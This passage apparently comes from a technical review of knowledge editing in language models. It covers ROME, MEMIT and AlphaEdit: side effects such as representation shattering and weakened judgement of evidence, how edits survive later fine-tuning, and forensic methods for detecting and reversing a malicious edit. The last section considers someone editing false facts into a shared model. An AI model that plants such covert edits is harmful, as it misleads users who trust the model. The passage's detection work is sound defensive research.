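Even a single edit worked less than half the time. An edit could make the right next word probable, but the model often recalled the old fact while reasoning and went back to it. Some models invented plausible explanations to reconcile the old and new facts, and some stopped addressing the question.

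On mathematics problems, ROME lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 2.74 points after 10 edits and to nearly zero after 100. AlphaEdit hardly changed the results after 100 edits and sometimes improved them slightly. These results conflict with Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion that parameter-based methods consistently degrade core abilities, largely regardless of the algorithm.

SCR beat every weight-editing method in these comparisons. In the reasoning model, it scored about six times as high as AlphaEdit on questions that require using the new fact. It also did best in nearly all tests with descriptions of events. These descriptions involve several people and details at once, and AlphaEdit did much worse on them than on single facts. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, not a conclusive account. They also do not reject weight editing entirely, and say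 it may still work under careful constraints or with better regularization.

### Representation shattering

A model may store related facts in a shared structure, so that editing one fact disturbs the others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, tested this with 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three separate circular orders. The facts state which entity comes one to four steps before or after another. They trained a two-layer transformer on these facts from scratch. The model learned the facts well, could combine them in new ways, and arranged its internal vectors for the entities in a ring.

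They then used ROME to change one fact so that an entity's neighbour was one to four steps away from its true place. To measure the effect on the ring, they computed the matrix $D$ of distances between every pair of entity vectors before and after the edit:

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_{\varnothing}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\varnothing}\rVert_F}.$$

The table shows the results for facts in a circular order that the edit should have left alone.

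| Steps moved | Change in recall (points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering". Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across edits, distortion explained about 90 percent of the variation in accuracy loss ($r^2 = 0.905$), but a longer move may also need a larger weight change, which could cause both. Nishi and colleagues do not claim a formal proof.

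To test this in a real model, they used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B. This model also represents the months as a ring. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The damage was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in the small model, which has far less room to store facts separately.

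### Losing track of good evidence

An edited model may also become worse at deciding which documents to believe. In September 2026, Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, tested this on facts that nobody had edited. Each test gives Qwen2.5 7B a question $q$ and a passage $c$ that may contradict what it remembers, and computes

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c),$$

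where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the remembered answer and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing one. Some passages agree with the model's memory. Others present the competing answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority.

The average of $M$ can hide the damage, because increases for some facts cancel decreases for others. Anand therefore measured the spread across 174 facts. A dispersion ratio of 0.62 means that the standard deviation after editing is 62 percent of the original, so the model treats different cases more alike. A second measure, AURC, tracks the error rate as the model's decisions are added in order from most to least confident. AURC rises when confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness.

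The table gives results after 1,000 edits. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Dispersion ratio | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise, matched in size | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Severe random noise | 37.25 | 25.97 | – | 0.088 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
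| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

Cautious LoRA training left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but the error rate on the most confident quarter of the model's decisions about evidence rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. However, the model's perplexity also tripled, and severe noise that produced a similar perplexity raised AURC nearly as much. MEMIT is stronger evidence that an edit can harm a model's judgement of evidence without much other damage, because it barely affected MMLU or perplexity but harmed that judgement more than severe noise did.

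Anand also gave the models retrieved documents for each question, always including one that was correct, one that was outdated and one that was deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2 percent before editing to 47.1 percent after LoRA and 45.4 percent after MEMIT. Real searches would rarely return such a hard mix. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because in Mistral 7B it varied threefold when only the order of the edits changed.

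AlphaEdit's low MMLU score means it had broken this model altogether. MEMIT did the same to Mistral. In both cases edit success stayed at 100 percent and the usual locality scores looked normal, so those tests alone would not have revealed the collapse.

### Five harmless layers that do harm together

MEMIT had changed five down-projections, and Anand tested what each contributed by restoring the original model and applying only some of the changes.

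| Changes applied | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|
| One layer only | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Four of the five | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| All five | 0.62 |

If the effects were additive, all five changes together would give a ratio of about 0.97. A researcher who checked the layers one at a time would have found nothing wrong, although removing any one of the five changes undid about half of the damage. A side effect can therefore depend on a combination of layers, as the success of a MEMIT edit does. MEMIT computes each layer's change with the earlier ones in place, so a later change applied alone receives inputs it was not designed for.

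The experiment does not show that editing a single layer is safe, because each change it tested was only one part of a spread-out edit. A method that writes the whole edit into one matrix has to make a larger change there, and Anand did not test such a method.

### How edits survive later training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, and this erases edited facts more easily than facts learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL and then trained it on unrelated web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions. Recall of pretrained facts stayed at about 80 percent throughout. Facts written by ROME and MEMIT were the most easily lost, except after training on factual statements, which had the same format as the edits. In that case, ROME's edits lasted best.

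*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training. On ZsRE, full fine-tuning removed an average of 38 percent of the edit success rate, and LoRA and a variant of it removed about 29 percent each. The effect of full fine-tuning differed widely between models, with a loss of 4.5 percent in GPT-J and 74 percent in Llama 2 7B.

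The next table shows success on ZsRE in Llama 2 7B, in percent.

| Method and number of edits | After editing | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 100 | 86.0 | 76.3 |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | 93.3 | 58.0 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 | 51.4 | 46.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 93.2 | 50.5 |

With 100 edits, AlphaEdit's edits were clearly more fragile than MEMIT's. With 1,000, AlphaEdit lost far more edits than MEMIT but still ended with slightly more working edits, because only about half of MEMIT's had succeeded initially. Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's use of the null space makes its edits fragile: the model's existing knowledge depends little on that space, so later training can overwrite it without disturbing that knowledge.

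Fine-tuning seems to overwhelm edits rather than reverse them. It moved the models' activations much further than editing had, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Models that lost an edit did not always return to their old answer. One edit changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Edits whose new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer.

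Freezing the edited layers protected edits in one of the two studies but not in the other. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers of GPT-2 XL after layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. When Cheng and colleagues trained all the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not changed, success for 1,000 CounterFact edits fell from 100 to 60.3 percent. This is probably because they also trained the layers below the edit. Changing those layers alters the keys that reach the edited matrices, and the edit may not respond to the new keys.

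Training only the edited layers reduced the edits' success further, to 57.8 percent, compared with 90.6 percent after training every layer. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest training the edited layers to remove unwanted edits. But the advantage may depend on the setup, because in their main comparison LoRA training cut the success of the same method's edits to 52.4 percent. Training only the edited layers also gave worse results on the new task, averaging 65.4 percent compared with 81.0 percent for training every layer.

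### Finding and undoing an edit

Someone could edit false information into a model and then share the model, so others have a reason to check the weights for edits. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied models with a single ROME edit in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*. Every row of ROME's rank-one change is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80 percent of these multiples have the same sign, which makes the rows of the edited matrix point in more similar directions. For some edits, the average similarity rose more than 175-fold in GPT-2 XL and 25-fold in GPT-J. In Llama 3, the signs are evenly split and the similarity hardly changes, so this test does not detect the edit.

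The edited weights also contain information about what the edit was. A simple classifier that had to choose among 30 relations, such as a person's native language, was right for 64.9 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL, 57.2 percent in GPT-J and 26.6 percent in Llama 3, compared with about 3 percent for guessing. Youssef and colleagues then trained one layer of the original model so that, when they inserted an edited matrix, the model would name the new object without any prompt about the fact. It named the correct object for about 99 percent of edits in the GPT models and more than 97 percent in Llama 3. This method requires the original model, and anyone who has that can restore the old matrix directly, so the method is useful for finding out what an attacker wrote rather than for undoing it.

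Reversing an edit can work without the original matrix. An edit has to write a strong signal, so it tends to appear among the largest components of the edited matrix's singular value decomposition. Youssef and colleagues removed the top $k$ components, and the table shows the percentage of cases in which the model then gave its original answer again.

| Components removed | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
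|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 32.3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 91.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 |
| 15 | 93.9 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

After 15 components were removed, GPT-2 XL still gave the false answer in 1.0 percent of cases, GPT-J in 2.3 percent and Llama 3 in 6.5 percent. The repair could reduce a model's general ability, because Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest components also support much of that ability.

Removing components from the matrix affects every edit in it, as does the shared mask that Holmov and colleagues used to recover old answers. An owner who used either method to remove false facts would also lose any useful corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to reverse chosen edits and preserve the others.
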